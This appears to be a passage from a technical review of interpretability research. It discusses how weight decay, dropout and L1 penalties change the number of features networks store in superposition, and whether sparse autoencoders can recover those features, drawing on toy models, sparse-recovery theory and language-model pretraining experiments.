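It might seem to contradict the earlier finding that weight decay reduces the number of stored features, but the two experiments have little in common apart from the word "decay":

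| | Liu and colleagues' sweep | Absolute-value networks |
|---|---|---|
| What decays | The weights that store features | The biases only |
| When | Throughout training | First half of training |
| Task | Reproduce the features | Compute absolute values from a mixture |
| Hidden layer | 10 to 100 dimensions for 1,000 features | 2,048 neurons for 512 features |
| What the researchers counted | Features with norm above 1/2 | Neurons that respond to one feature |

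In the sweep, stronger decay raised the penalty on the weights until storing features no longer reduced the total loss. In the absolute-value networks, decay lowers the thresholds that keep unrelated features from activating a neuron. A network can also gain monosemantic neurons while representing exactly the same features, so the two counts needn't change together.

Theory for a much simpler network also shows that it matters whether decay includes the biases. Boursier and Flammarion (2023), in *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*, studied networks with one hidden ReLU layer and a single input. They proved that when the penalty covers the biases as well as the weights, the solution with the smallest norm is unique and has few bends. Leaving out the biases changes the quantity being minimized and removes the factor responsible for this result. Their penalty is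 permanent, so the theorem doesn't predict what a temporary decay will do.

### Why the result may not carry over to language models

The decoder trains on squared error, while language models train on cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) argued that this difference matters. Their team at Anthropic, which included Jermyn and Schiefer, had tried to make models monosemantic by forcing their activations to be sparse, in the extreme case allowing only one neuron to fire at a time. This eliminated superposition, but neurons remained polysemantic.

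They illustrate the reason with a single neuron that either fires or doesn't, and four equally common features, A to D. Exactly one feature is present at a time, and each predicts a different next token. The squared errors in the table come from a direct calculation that treats the prediction as four probabilities.

| The neuron fires for | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.82 | 0.50 |
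| A or B | 0.69 | 0.50 |

A polysemantic neuron and a neuron reserved for one rare feature do equally well under squared error, as in the decoder, but the polysemantic neuron does better under cross-entropy. The cross-entropy loss here is ln 4 minus the entropy of the neuron's output, so it is lowest when the neuron fires half the time. A neuron reserved for one rare feature fires much less often than that.

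The tie depends on the features being equally common. If A occurs 40% of the time and the others 20% each, a neuron that fires only for A has a squared error of 0.40, against 0.47 for one that fires for A or B, while their cross-entropies are equal. The example also depends on having fewer neurons than features. With four neurons, each could represent one feature, and the loss would be zero under either measure. Bricken and colleagues nevertheless concluded that changes to the architecture can't make a language model fully monosemantic, and turned to SAEs.

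A partial reduction in polysemanticity may still be possible. *Training for Interpretability* describes preliminary experiments with a small language model. Letting only the most active neurons fire reduced polysemanticity by about 30% and capability by less than 4%, but forcing neurons to be less correlated with one another made them more polysemantic.

None of these experiments tests the negative starting bias, and nobody seems to have published a test of it in a language model. One obstacle is that some models have no bias terms, as *Learning Towards Emergence* (2025) points out. Researchers also disagree about whether monosemantic neurons are worth encouraging. The review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) calls the question unsettled, citing one study in which making neurons less monosemantic improved performance and another in which monosemanticity rose with a model's capacity.

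## When fewer stored features make activations easier to decompose

A penalty that reduces superposition doesn't necessarily make it easier to decompose a network's activations (to work out the features from the activations alone). Shi and colleagues split this task into finding the feature directions and, once those are known, finding each feature's value on a given input. An SAE has to solve both problems, but the classical theory of sparse recovery covers only the second.

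### A guarantee for known directions

Suppose that the feature directions are known and have length 1, and that μ is the largest overlap between any two of them, ignoring sign. If k features are active, an algorithm can recover their values exactly from the hidden activations h whenever

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

According to *Probabilistic Recovery Guarantees for Sparsely Corrupted Signals* (2012), this holds both for a search for the sparsest explanation of h and for a search that minimizes the sum of absolute values, which requires much less computation. Tropp (2004), in *Greed is Good*, gave a condition under which both the second method and a greedy method that picks one direction at a time succeed.

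Since μ has a geometric minimum, so does the difficulty. The table gives the best case for a layer with m = 100 dimensions.

| Stored features | Smallest possible μ | Features that can be active at once |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.010 | 50 |
| 110 | 0.030 | 17 |
| 200 | 0.071 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 0.095 | 5 |
| 3,200 | 0.098 | 5 |

For 1,000 features, 1/μ is about 10.5, so the guarantee requires k to be below 5.8. For 200 features, the limit is 7.6. A penalty that removes 800 of the 1,000 features therefore raises the number that can be active at once under the guarantee only from five to seven. The guarantee covers many active features only when the layer has almost no superposition left. It is even weaker when the directions are less carefully arranged. Among 1,000 random directions in 100 dimensions, the largest overlap is about 0.45, so the guarantee covers only one active feature.

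This guarantee covers the worst case. For example, four directions pointing to the corners of a tetrahedron have overlaps of −1/3 and add up to zero, so w₁ + w₂ = −w₃ − w₄. Features 1 and 2 at a value of 1 therefore produce exactly the same activations as features 3 and 4 at −1, and no algorithm can determine which pair is active. The formula correctly excludes k = 2 here. *Coherence-based Partial Exact Recovery Condition for OMP/OLS* (2012) cites a proof that such ambiguous cases exist at the threshold for every k. But most sets of directions and most inputs don't produce this ambiguity. Even for the tetrahedron, it disappears if features can't be negative, as in the toy autoencoder.

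Guarantees for typical inputs allow more active features in wide layers. *Identification of Matrices having a Sparse Representation* (2015) describes a guarantee with a failure probability of at most 2n·exp(−1/(8μ²k)). Apart from a logarithmic factor, the permitted k grows with 1/μ² instead of 1/μ, or roughly with m instead of √m. The constants are loose, though, and for 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, the bound exceeds 1 and so guarantees nothing once two features are active.

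Shi and colleagues also review a stronger result. With suitable feature directions, such as random ones, a width of order k log(n/k) is enough to recover every input with k active features. The required width therefore depends mainly on how many features are active together and only weakly on how many the layer stores, so a penalty that removes features should help mostly by lowering the number active at once.

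### Finding the directions as well

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs find known feature directions. They placed 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 features active on average. The largest overlap among that many random directions is about 0.49, so the classical guarantee covers one active feature. Each SAE had 3,200 latents (a latent is one entry of the SAE's code, with its own learned direction) and a target of 20 active latents, which matched the average number of active features.

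When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of the largest latents on each input, found 99.9% of the directions. The three other designs found almost none, though each explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. BatchTopK, for example, came close to only 3 of the 3,200 directions. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the difference to TopK's strict limit on the number of latents for each input. The amount of superposition was the same in every case, so it isn't enough on its own to predict how well an SAE will do.

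In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed SAEs without biases or an L1 term. They proved that as feature sparsity approaches 1, the best SAE recovers every feature exactly, provided that no two feature directions have a positive overlap. Recovery generally fails when features are less sparse.

A layer with m dimensions has room for at most 2m directions without positive overlaps, so the recovery theorem can't cover a network that stores ten features per dimension. It can cover some of the networks that penalties produce. In Pona's five-feature model, dropout reduced the number of stored features, replacing a pentagon, whose neighbouring directions have positive overlaps, with two antipodal pairs, which have none and exactly reach the limit of 2m.

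The classical guarantee reverses this ranking. It allows one active feature for the pentagon (μ = 0.81) and none for antipodal pairs (μ = 1). The guarantee has to cover negative values, and feature 1 at −1 produces the same activation as its opposite partner at +1. Features in the toy autoencoder are never negative, so Cui and colleagues' result is more relevant.

### Features that are no longer there

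If the network has dropped a feature completely, its vector is zero and the activations contain no information about it, except that its value could still be guessed from any correlated features. An SAE then has fewer directions to find, but it can't find one for the dropped feature.

In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, an autoencoder trained without any penalty compressed 32 features of decreasing importance into eight dimensions at 95% sparsity. It stored 22 features and dropped the ten least important. A TopK SAE with four active latents found all 22 in each of three runs, while an L1 SAE with about the same number of active latents found 77% on average. The TopK SAE's recovery score is therefore 100% when measured against the stored features but only 69% when measured against the original 32.

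Reconstruction error was a poor measure of feature recovery in the same experiment. The TopK SAE's error was about 34 times lower with 13 active latents than with four, but with 13 it recovered only 11% of the stored features. Each input activated about one stored feature on average, so most of the extra latents had no separate feature to represent.

Weight decay mostly removes rare features, which SAEs tend to miss anyway. In a second test, Korznikov and colleagues gave features very uneven frequencies, from about 3 inputs in a million to 6 in a hundred. The TopK SAE found 43% of the features and the other designs found 7% to 9%, almost exclusively the most frequent ones. If the 43% were exactly the most frequent features, they would account for about 98.6% of all feature occurrences, by direct calculation. Removing the other 57% would hardly change the activations, but it would raise the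 share of features found from 43% to nearly 100% without the SAE finding any more features.

The frequencies also determine how much a penalty lowers the number of features active at once. If weight decay left only the 100 most frequent features in Liu and colleagues' model, which has 1,000 features and 100 dimensions, the number of stored features would fall by 90%. The average number active at once would also fall by 90% if all features were equally common, but by only 31% if frequency were proportional to 1/i (α = 1), because the discarded features were rarely active.

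### Features with shorter directions

If a penalty shortens every feature direction by the same factor, rescaling the activations before training the SAE undoes the change. Shortening matters when it is uneven, or when the activations contain noise that doesn't shrink with the feature directions.

Weight decay can shorten some feature directions more than others. In the earlier single-feature calculation, a feature active on 10% of inputs kept a norm of 0.92, while one active on 2% had a norm of 0.50. Leaving a feature out of an SAE adds error in proportion to its frequency times its squared norm. With decay, leaving out the common feature therefore adds 17 times as much error as leaving out the rare one, compared with 5 times as much without decay. Representing the rare feature reduces the SAE's error much less than it would without decay, even though the network still stores the feature.

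An L1 SAE has a further problem with weak features. If a feature contributes an activation of size a, and one latent of length 1 points in exactly the right direction, the latent's best value is

max(0, a − λ/2)

Setting λ to 0.2 removes 11% of the common feature's activation at full strength and 20% of the rare one's. The rare feature's latent activates only when the feature's value exceeds 0.2, compared with 0.11 for the common feature.

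*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* measured this loss directly by training an L1 SAE, fixing which latents were active on each input, and refitting only their sizes. The sizes rose by 22.5% on average and the reconstruction error fell by 91%. In a TopK SAE, the same procedure lowered the error by 65% but left the average size almost unchanged, so TopK had not made the latents systematically too small. But TopK selects latents by size, so it is more likely to drop a weak feature when several features are active.

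How strongly features activate may also matter. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* proves that features are identifiable under several conditions, including that few enough are active together and that each has a large enough average magnitude when present.

In practice, though, uneven shrinkage may affect few features. Liu and colleagues found that under positive weight decay, almost all feature norms were near 0 or 1. Such a network has mostly lost its weak features instead of storing them with small norms.

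### Features with similar directions

Prieto and colleagues' maps suggested that weight decay groups the directions of related words more tightly. An SAE can then represent two related features with a single latent that points between them. If the two directions have length 1 and overlap ρ, and only one of the features is active, the merged latent misses a fraction

(1 − ρ)/2

of the squared activation. That is half when the directions are perpendicular, but only 5% when ρ = 0.9. Tighter clusters therefore make merging less costly for the SAE.

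Merged latents are harder to notice when features overlap more. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* counts a feature as found if some latent has a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with it. If two features have a cosine similarity of ρ, a merged latent pointing midway between them has a similarity of √((1 + ρ)/2) with each, so both count as found whenever ρ is above 0.62. At a threshold of 0.8, an overlap of 0.28 is enough. A penalty that packed related features closer together could therefore raise this score just by making merged latents pass. Requiring a different latent for each feature would prevent that.

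SAEs can also merge features whose directions aren't similar. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* analyses perpendicular features that are either on or off. If every latent stands for one feature, each active latent removes one unit of squared error. A latent pointing along the sum of two features removes two units when both are present. An SAE with few latents, or a tight limit on how many can be active, therefore achieves lower error by merging features that often occur together.

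The paper also tested this with 20 features in six dimensions, where the directions had to overlap. The researchers trained TopK SAEs with an added penalty on mixed directions. Reducing the mixing also led to more active latents or a higher reconstruction error.

Mixing can also be partial. In a toy experiment in *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), one feature was correlated with four others. The latents for those four picked up a component of the first feature's direction, which was positive when the correlation was positive and negative when it was negative. Without correlation, there was no mixing. Because the correlations come from the data, changing the network's weight decay would not remove this source of error, though it could make the error larger or smaller by moving the feature directions.

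In the earlier example of ten correlated words, strong weight decay left one shared direction for all ten. An SAE with one latent for that direction describes the activations correctly, because the network no longer represents the differences between the words. Merging the words into one latent would be a mistake if the network still stored a separate direction for each, even if those directions were similar.

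The opposite error is splitting, in which several latents represent one feature of the network. Shi and colleagues note that an SAE that splits features can still score well on common evaluations. Clusters may encourage splitting in a wide SAE, because the SAE can use fewer active latents if it gives each common combination of related words its own latent.

### Two features on opposite signs of one neuron

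Both dropout and the L1 penalty can put two features on one neuron with opposite signs. Someone who examines only the inputs that excite the neuron most strongly, regardless of sign, will see a mixture. An SAE can separate the two easily. It needs one latent that points along the neuron's axis and another that points the opposite way:

z₁ = ReLU(h), z₂ = ReLU(−h)

If only one of the features is active at a time, this reconstructs the neuron exactly, and each latent responds to one feature.

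Trained SAEs don't always seem to learn a separate latent for each feature in an antipodal pair. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* found two pairs in which both features had the same best-matching latent, with an absolute cosine similarity above 0.999 for the feature on the negative side. The latent fired on every test input for one feature and never for the other. The paper concludes that the SAE had learned one latent for each axis. But because the matching ignored sign, a second latent pointing the opposite way could have existed and narrowly lost the match.

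A third pair in the same autoencoder suggests that an SAE can separate the two members of a pair. In the worse SAE, which had 13 active latents, both members matched the same latent. In the better SAE, which had four, each member matched a latent that fired for it, which suggests that they had separate latents. Matching with signs would have shown whether the members of each of the three pairs had separate latents.

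Some newer SAEs have two-sided latents, which can be negative as well as positive. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests several SAEs of this kind. A two-sided latent is efficient when its two signs represent opposites of one property, but it could reproduce the polysemantic neuron if two unrelated features share an axis by chance.

No SAE can fully separate a pair of opposite features when both are active. In an example from Cui and colleagues, opposite features with values 1.0 and 0.8 leave a hidden activation of 0.2, and the SAE outputs 0.2 and 0. If features are independent and 95% sparse, the second feature in a pair is active on 5% of the inputs where the first is active.

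The second example has three features in a triangle, with values 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0. Part of this error comes from the SAE and part from the network. The three feature directions add up to zero, so subtracting 0.3 from every value leaves the hidden activations unchanged. A better decoder could therefore return 0.4, 0.2 and 0, but no decoder could distinguish those values from the original ones.

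### Comparing networks trained with different penalties

The most direct test would be to train the same toy autoencoder at several penalty strengths and count how many known features an SAE recovers from each. Nobody seems to have published this. Bereska and colleagues fitted SAEs to parity networks trained with dropout, but they had no list of the networks' true features to check the latents against.

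The small test of L1 and squared weight penalties described earlier comes closer, because its eight features were known. In networks trained with the squared penalty and GELU, the SAE directions overlapped less than in the baseline, but the SAE's reconstruction error was 55% higher (1.44 against 0.93). This evidence is weak, because the baseline error had a standard deviation of 0.98 across ten random seeds, larger than its mean. The test also didn't match latents to the eight features, so it can't show which networks' features were easier to find.

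A better experiment would rescale each network's activations to the same average size, use the same SAE settings throughout, and match each latent to at most one feature, taking sign into account. It would also report recovery separately for the features that every network stores. If a penalty raises recovery of these shared features, it has made them easier to find. If only the overall recovery percentage rises, the penalty may simply have removed the features that the SAE would have missed.

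## What trained language models show

Nobody has a complete list of the features inside a trained language model, so researchers can't count how many a penalty removed. They can measure proxies, such as the model's output vectors, the rank of its weight matrices or the number of effective features in an SAE. Most of these measurements come from finished models that differ in many ways at once, and only a few from training runs where a single penalty was changed.

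### Output vectors in four model families

A language model's output matrix is the closest counterpart to the toy autoencoder's W. It holds one vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary. The model scores each possible next token by multiplying that token's vector by the final hidden activations. Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature, so n is the vocabulary size, more than 50,000, and m is the width of the model. They examined open models from the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia families, with 70 million to 72 billion parameters.

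Every token had a vector of nonzero length, so by the toy model's standard these models represented every token. Since there are far more tokens than dimensions, Liu and colleagues concluded that all four model families are in strong superposition. They also rescaled each vector to length 1 and found that the mean squared overlap between tokens fell roughly as 1/m, as it does in toy models that store every feature. The data were noisy, and the researchers did not fit a line to them.

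The 1/m result is weak evidence about training, because random vectors have the same average. For 50,000 tokens and 768 dimensions, the geometric minimum is 0.00128, while random directions give 1/768, or 0.00130. An untrained output matrix would pass the same test. The measurement does rule out a very lopsided arrangement, in which most tokens cluster around a few directions.

The norms are also harder to interpret than in the autoencoder. When a feature is absent there, the ReLU usually sets its output to zero, and the feature's direction then gets no gradient through that output. A language model turns its scores into probabilities with a softmax, so each token's probability depends on the scores of all the tokens. If the final activations are h, and the model gives token j a probability of p_j when another token is correct, the gradient of the loss on token j's vector is p_j h. Every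 position therefore contributes a gradient to every token's vector, even for tokens that never occur in the data. A token's vector may have a nonzero norm only because the model has learned to keep that token's probability low.

The loss provides better evidence. Liu and colleagues measured it on four text collections and fitted

L = C/m^a + L₀

with the same C and exponent a for all models, and a separate constant L₀ for each combination of family and text collection. The constants allow for the part of the loss that no amount of width removes, such as the unpredictability of text. The fitted exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04. For the Chinchilla models, which DeepMind trained to study scaling, they inferred 0.88 ± 0.06 from published results.

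These exponents are much closer to what the toy model predicts with strong superposition than without it. Token frequencies follow a power law with α close to 1. If a model with 50,000 such features stored only the m most frequent, widening it from 500 to 5,000 dimensions would halve the part of the loss that depends on width. With an exponent of 0.91, the same widening reduces that part to 12% of its original value.

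The match still doesn't show that superposition is the cause. The wider models in these families are also deeper, and depth may lower the loss for unrelated reasons. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that a well-designed model balances the losses from limited width and limited depth, so the two should shrink at similar rates. If that's right, the total loss can have an exponent near 1 even though superposition accounts for only part of it.

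Token vectors also aren't the features people usually want from an SAE. A hidden layer may represent that a text is in French or that a sentence is sarcastic, and neither property has its own vector in the output matrix. Liu and colleagues note that the vocabulary size may be only a lower bound on the number of independent things in language. A penalty could therefore remove thousands of hidden features and still leave a vector for every token.

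### Why a coefficient of 0.1 doesn't carry over

In the toy models with 10,240 features, a weight decay coefficient of 0.1 left roughly one stored feature per dimension. According to *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026), 0.1 has become a kind of default for pretraining language models, at least where the settings are known. If OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia used a similar value and behaved like the toy models, they would drop most of their vocabulary. Liu and colleagues didn't compare these families by decay setting, so their data can't show whether stronger decay goes with less superposition.

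They didn't study why language models are in strong superposition, but they suggest two possible reasons. One is that any sentence contains only a tiny fraction of the vocabulary, and sparse features favour superposition. The other is the cross-entropy loss. To see how it depends on overlap, they assumed that the final activations point exactly along the correct token's vector w_i and expanded the loss for small overlaps. The part that depends on width is about

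½ e^(−‖w_i‖) Σ_{j≠i} (w_i·w_j/‖w_i‖)²

This falls as 1/m, like the squared-error loss, but it also keeps falling as the vector gets longer, whereas the autoencoder reconstructs a feature best when its norm is near 1. Cross-entropy therefore resists shrinkage in a way that squared error does not. This resistance has a limit because several next tokens are often plausible in real text.

Wide layers also have room for many nearly perpendicular features, about m²/2 in the toy models. The same formula gives almost 295,000 at a width of 768, far more than the vocabulary of most of these language models. But room can't be the whole explanation, because toy models with widths of 256, 512 and 1,024 still stored only about m features with a coefficient of 0.1, even though m²/2 is well above 10,240 at those widths.

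A simpler reason is that the same weight decay coefficient can shrink weights by very different amounts. AdamW multiplies the coefficient by the learning rate, and toy models use large learning rates. The table shows how much a vector would shrink over a full run if it received no gradient, assuming the learning rate warms up briefly and then follows a cosine decay to zero. The language-model column uses plausible round numbers, not the settings of a particular model.

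| | Toy model, m = 8 | Toy model, m = 1,024 | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decay coefficient | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Peak learning rate | 0.02 | 0.006 | 0.0003 |
| Steps | 20,000 | 20,000 | 150,000 |
| Total shrinkage without a gradient | 490 million-fold | 380-fold | 9-fold |

How quickly weight decay erases a vector also matters. At the peak learning rate, an unused vector loses about 63% of its length in 500 steps in the narrowest toy model and in about 33,000 steps in the language model. With a power law of α = 1.2, the rarest toy feature occurs only about three times in those 500 steps. If the language model processes a million tokens per step, a token that appears once per 100 million tokens occurs about 330 times in 33,000 steps, so training has many more chances to restore its vector.

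Language models also contain normalization layers, which rescale the activations, so the weights that feed into such a layer can shrink together without changing its output. If a training recipe exempts the output matrix from weight decay, the decay coefficient has no direct effect on the token vectors.

### Pretraining runs that differ only in weight decay

Han and colleagues trained Llama-2 models with 0.5, 1 and 4 billion parameters and OLMo-2 models with 1 billion. They varied the weight decay coefficient and held the other settings fixed. Most runs used 20 training tokens per parameter, and one group used 140. They wanted to know how well the models adapt to new tasks, but several of their measurements are also relevant to superposition.

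In the Llama-2 models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, weight decay coefficients below 0.1 had little effect on the validation loss. If a coefficient of 0.1 removed most of the features a language model could usefully store, reducing it towards zero should lower the loss noticeably. It didn't, which is probably the best available sign that ordinary decay doesn't remove features from these models the way it does from the toy autoencoder. This isn't conclusive, because decay also stabilizes training, and that benefit could offset the increase in loss from missing features.

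At 20 tokens per parameter, stronger weight decay often helped, and the lowest validation losses came at coefficients between 0.5 and 1.0, depending on the model. With longer training, weaker decay gave lower loss. The OLMo-2 model's loss was 2.609 at a coefficient of 0.1, 2.621 at 0.3 and 2.706 at 1.0. The toy sweep showed no benefit from stronger decay. Its models had lower loss when they stored more features, and ordinary decay tended to reduce the number they stored.

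The toy theory applies more directly to the rank of the attention matrices. An attention layer scores pairs of tokens with the product of two matrices, the query and key matrices, and the scores determine which earlier tokens it uses. Han and colleagues revisit an argument by Kobayashi and colleagues that a squared penalty on two such factors amounts to a penalty on the sum of the product's singular values, which measure its strength along each of its main directions. Weak directions should then disappear rather than just shrink, as in the earlier calculation for a single toy feature.

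The measurements fit this, but only at high coefficients. In OLMo-2, weight decay of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the query-key product, which stayed close to full rank at the default of 0.1. A second product, which determines what information attention moves between positions, kept nearly full rank even at 1.0. In the Llama-2 models, the rank of this second product collapsed at still higher coefficients, and performance dropped too. The threshold from the toy calculation may therefore exist in real models, but well above the usual setting. A lower rank doesn't by itself mean fewer features or less overlap, because the remaining features could share the remaining directions.

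Han and colleagues also trained linear classifiers, called probes, on the hidden activations to tell positive film reviews from negative ones and to sort news articles into four topics. Probes were generally more accurate at every layer in models trained with stronger weight decay, with some exceptions. This is the result that most resembles easier decomposition, since a probe succeeds when a property lies along a direction it can separate from the rest.

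The probe result is still far from showing that an SAE would work better. A probe is trained on labelled examples of the property it detects, whereas an SAE is trained without labels. Sentiment and topic are also broad, common properties, which should be among the last that weight decay removes. The toy results predict losses among rare features, which these probes didn't test. Merging related words could even improve a topic probe. If a model stored one shared direction for all sports words, articles would be easier to sort by topic, but the differences between the words would be lost.

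A preliminary experiment suggests that weight decay can merge duplicated content. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026) studies models that see text in several separate encodings and tend to relearn the same content for each. The models had 14.7 million parameters, and the decay coefficient ranged from 0 to 0.2. When the training data included paired examples, the loss could drop abruptly. Stronger decay made this drop larger with eight encodings and also produced it with six. One of those eight-encoding models reached a loss of 4.035, lower than any model with two encodings.

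Weight decay probably favours one shared representation over several copies, because copies require extra weight. Merging the copies would reduce the number of features without losing information, which is better than dropping rare features. However, the only evidence for this is the loss, since nobody counted the features in these models or checked whether their directions had merged.

### Dropout in older and newer models

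The dropout results may matter less for current language models, because many developers have stopped using dropout. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) lists BERT, GPT-2 and T5 as models trained with a dropout rate of 0.1, while the LLaMA papers report none. Dropout was mainly meant to prevent overfitting, and large models have little opportunity to overfit because they usually train on each example about once.

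When developers did use dropout, they chose rates that were low by the standards of the toy experiments. At GPT-2's rate of 0.1, the variance of the dropout noise is one sixth of its value at 0.4, the rate in the main autoencoder experiment. Low rates also tended to turn features away from the neuron axes in the toy autoencoder, so there is little reason to expect GPT-2's features to align with its neurons.

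Liu and colleagues found nonzero norms and small overlaps among GPT-2's output vectors, as in the other three model families. These results can't isolate the effect of dropout on GPT-2, because the families also differ in training data, vocabulary, architecture and probably weight decay.

Liu, Bauer and Manning isolated the effect of dropout by pretraining BERT and two sizes of Pythia (160 million and 1.4 billion parameters) with dropout rates of 0, 0.1 and 0.3. They also tried applying dropout only during the first 35% of training. Models without dropout had lower losses and did better on tests of grammar and question answering, and the harm from dropout grew with the rate. Dropout also raised the loss in the toy autoencoder, but one can't tell from a higher loss which features changed.

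Their experiments on changing facts in BERT are more relevant. They took statements relating a subject to an object, shuffled the objects, and tried to make the model produce the new pairings under many phrasings. With MEND, which converts gradients into small changes to the weights, edits succeeded more often in models trained without dropout. With ReFT, which changes the hidden activations instead, they found no significant difference.

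They suggest that dropout makes a model store several independent copies of a fact, so editing one copy leaves the others in place. This would fit the argument from coding theory that dropout favours redundancy, and the proposal that redundancy leaves less room for distinct features. But the evidence is indirect, and one of the two methods didn't show the effect. A model can also be harder to edit for reasons unrelated to copying. Measuring how many neurons each fact depends on, or fitting SAEs to both kinds of model, would test the idea more directly.

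### L1 penalties and the problem of scale

There is even less evidence about L1 penalties on activations, because developers rarely train language models with them. A brief search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no pretraining run that varied only an L1 penalty and then measured how well an SAE decomposed the resulting model. The closest evidence is from the small language model described earlier, in which letting only the most active neurons fire reduced polysemanticity by about 30%. However, that method limits the number of active neurons directly rather than through an L1 penalty, and the experiment measured neurons rather than SAE directions.

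An L1 experiment on a language model would also have to account for weight decay. As in the earlier decoder networks, a layer of ReLU neurons can reduce the L1 penalty by shrinking its activations and enlarging its outgoing weights. Weight decay limits this by penalizing the larger weights.

A direct calculation shows how closely the two penalties depend on each other. Suppose that a neuron contributes a fixed amount s, equal to its typical activation a times its outgoing weight v. With an L1 penalty of λ₁a and a squared penalty of λ₂v², the network can choose a to minimize

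λ₁a + λ₂s²/a²

The lowest total penalty is proportional to λ₁^(2/3) λ₂^(1/3). Doubling the weight decay raises the penalty on a contribution as much as increasing the L1 coefficient by 41%, and without decay the penalty can shrink to zero. The calculation leaves out decay on the incoming weights and uses a squared penalty instead of AdamW, so the exact numbers won't carry over. Still, an L1 coefficient in such a layer can't be interpreted without knowing the weight decay.

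### Feature counts and clusters without a comparison

Bereska and colleagues applied their count of effective features to Pythia-70M, a small language model, using SAEs that other researchers had already trained. The count was highest in the model's second MLP layer (numbered MLP 1). About 21,000 SAE directions were active there at least some of the time, but many were active only rarely. The paper gives 5,600 effective features in its main text but 10,000, or 20 times the number of neurons, in a figure caption. The layer's output has 512 dimensions, so these counts correspond to about 11 and 20 effective features per dimension.

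Both figures are far above 1, which at face value means the layer is in superposition, but the measure is more reliable for comparisons. The number of effective features was highest in the model's MLP layers and lowest in its attention layers. It rose in the early layers, fell in the middle and rose again before a final drop.

These measurements all come from one model with one set of training choices, so they can't show what weight decay, dropout or an L1 penalty did. Comparing layers is not a substitute for comparing models trained with different penalties, because layers have different functions and an SAE may fit some of them better than others.

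The same limitation applies to the small transformer that Prieto and colleagues trained to check their results on correlated words. They call it a two-layer model, but they describe a single block of attention and MLP. The model had a vocabulary of 16,000 words and a width of 768, and they trained it on Wikipedia text without dropout and with a weight decay of 0.05. The word vectors clustered by meaning, and the months formed a circle in calendar order, as in the autoencoder.

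The transformer's task was unusually close to the autoencoder's. At each position it had to output which words had appeared so far, whereas an ordinary language model predicts the next word. Using the correlations between words clearly helps a model store a set of them, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the geometry can persist across architectures than across tasks.

The transformer was also never trained without weight decay, but its settings suggest that clusters don't need much of it. At the starting learning rate of 0.0003, its coefficient of 0.05 removes 0.0015% of each weight per step, about 270 times less than the estimated 0.4% in the autoencoder with a coefficient of 4. The transformer had about 21 words per dimension, so the shortage of dimensions may have been enough to produce the clusters, as it was in the narrow autoencoders.

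### The missing comparison

The same brief search found no study that pretrained models differing only in weight decay or only in dropout and then fitted matching SAEs to each model, though one may exist. Most of what such a study would need already exists. Han and colleagues have trained language models that differ only in weight decay, and Liu, Bauer and Manning have released the models from their dropout experiments. The study would still need to fit SAEs to the same layers of each model, with the same settings and with activations rescaled to the same average size.

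Reconstruction error and feature counts alone wouldn't settle the question, because a model that has lost its rare features gives the SAE less to reconstruct. Researchers could avoid this problem by training new models on text that contains planted features. For instance, they could invent a few hundred facts and insert them at frequencies from common to extremely rare. After training, they could use a probe with labelled examples to test whether the activations still contain each fact, then search the SAE for a direction that corresponds to it.

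If the probe finds a fact and the SAE doesn't, the model has stored it in a form that the SAE misses. If neither finds it, the model has probably dropped it, or at least doesn't store it along a single direction. If the toy results carry over, strong weight decay will make the rarest facts disappear first and leave the common ones no harder to find, while dropout will reduce the total number of facts and spread each remaining one over more neurons.

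The comparison needs several random seeds at each setting, because language models and SAEs vary from run to run. It should match models on loss as well as on training time, since a heavily penalized model may lack rare facts only because it has learned less overall. Stopping the unpenalized model early, as in the dropout experiment on the toy autoencoder, would show whether that fully explains the difference.
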